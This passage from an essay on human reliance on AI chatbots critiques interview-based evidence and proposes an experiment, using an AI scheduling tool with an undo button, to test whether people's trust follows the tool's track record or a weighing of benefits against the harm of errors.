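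The interviews suggest that some people reason this way, but they are weaker evidence that most do. The researchers recruited daily users, so they would have missed people who gave up after an early failure. They also acknowledge that their data can't establish causes. People can also keep using a chatbot without accepting its answers. The business owner, for example, could have kept asking it for advice but never again left a presentation to it. People might weigh benefits and drawbacks when they decide whether to open the chatbot, and use its track record to decide which answers to believe.

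An experiment could separate the two accounts by changing how much harm errors do without changing how often they occur. New users of an AI scheduling tool could receive the same sequence of good and bad suggestions for two months. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half would get a button that easily and completely undoes any mistake. If reliance depends only on the tool's record, the two groups should accept its suggestions equally often. If people weigh the benefits of good suggestions against the harm from bad ones, those with the button should accept more suggestions immediately, before they have new evidence about the tool's reliability.

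The researchers would need to ask both groups how reliable they thought the tool was, in case the button made the tool seem more dependable. They would also need to record how often people consulted the tool and how often they accepted its suggestions, and to include everyone who started. A serious error later in the study would provide another test. If trust builds step by step, people should use the tool less after the error and return to it gradually as it performs well. If gains matter more, those who benefit most should keep using it even as their estimates of its reliability fall.
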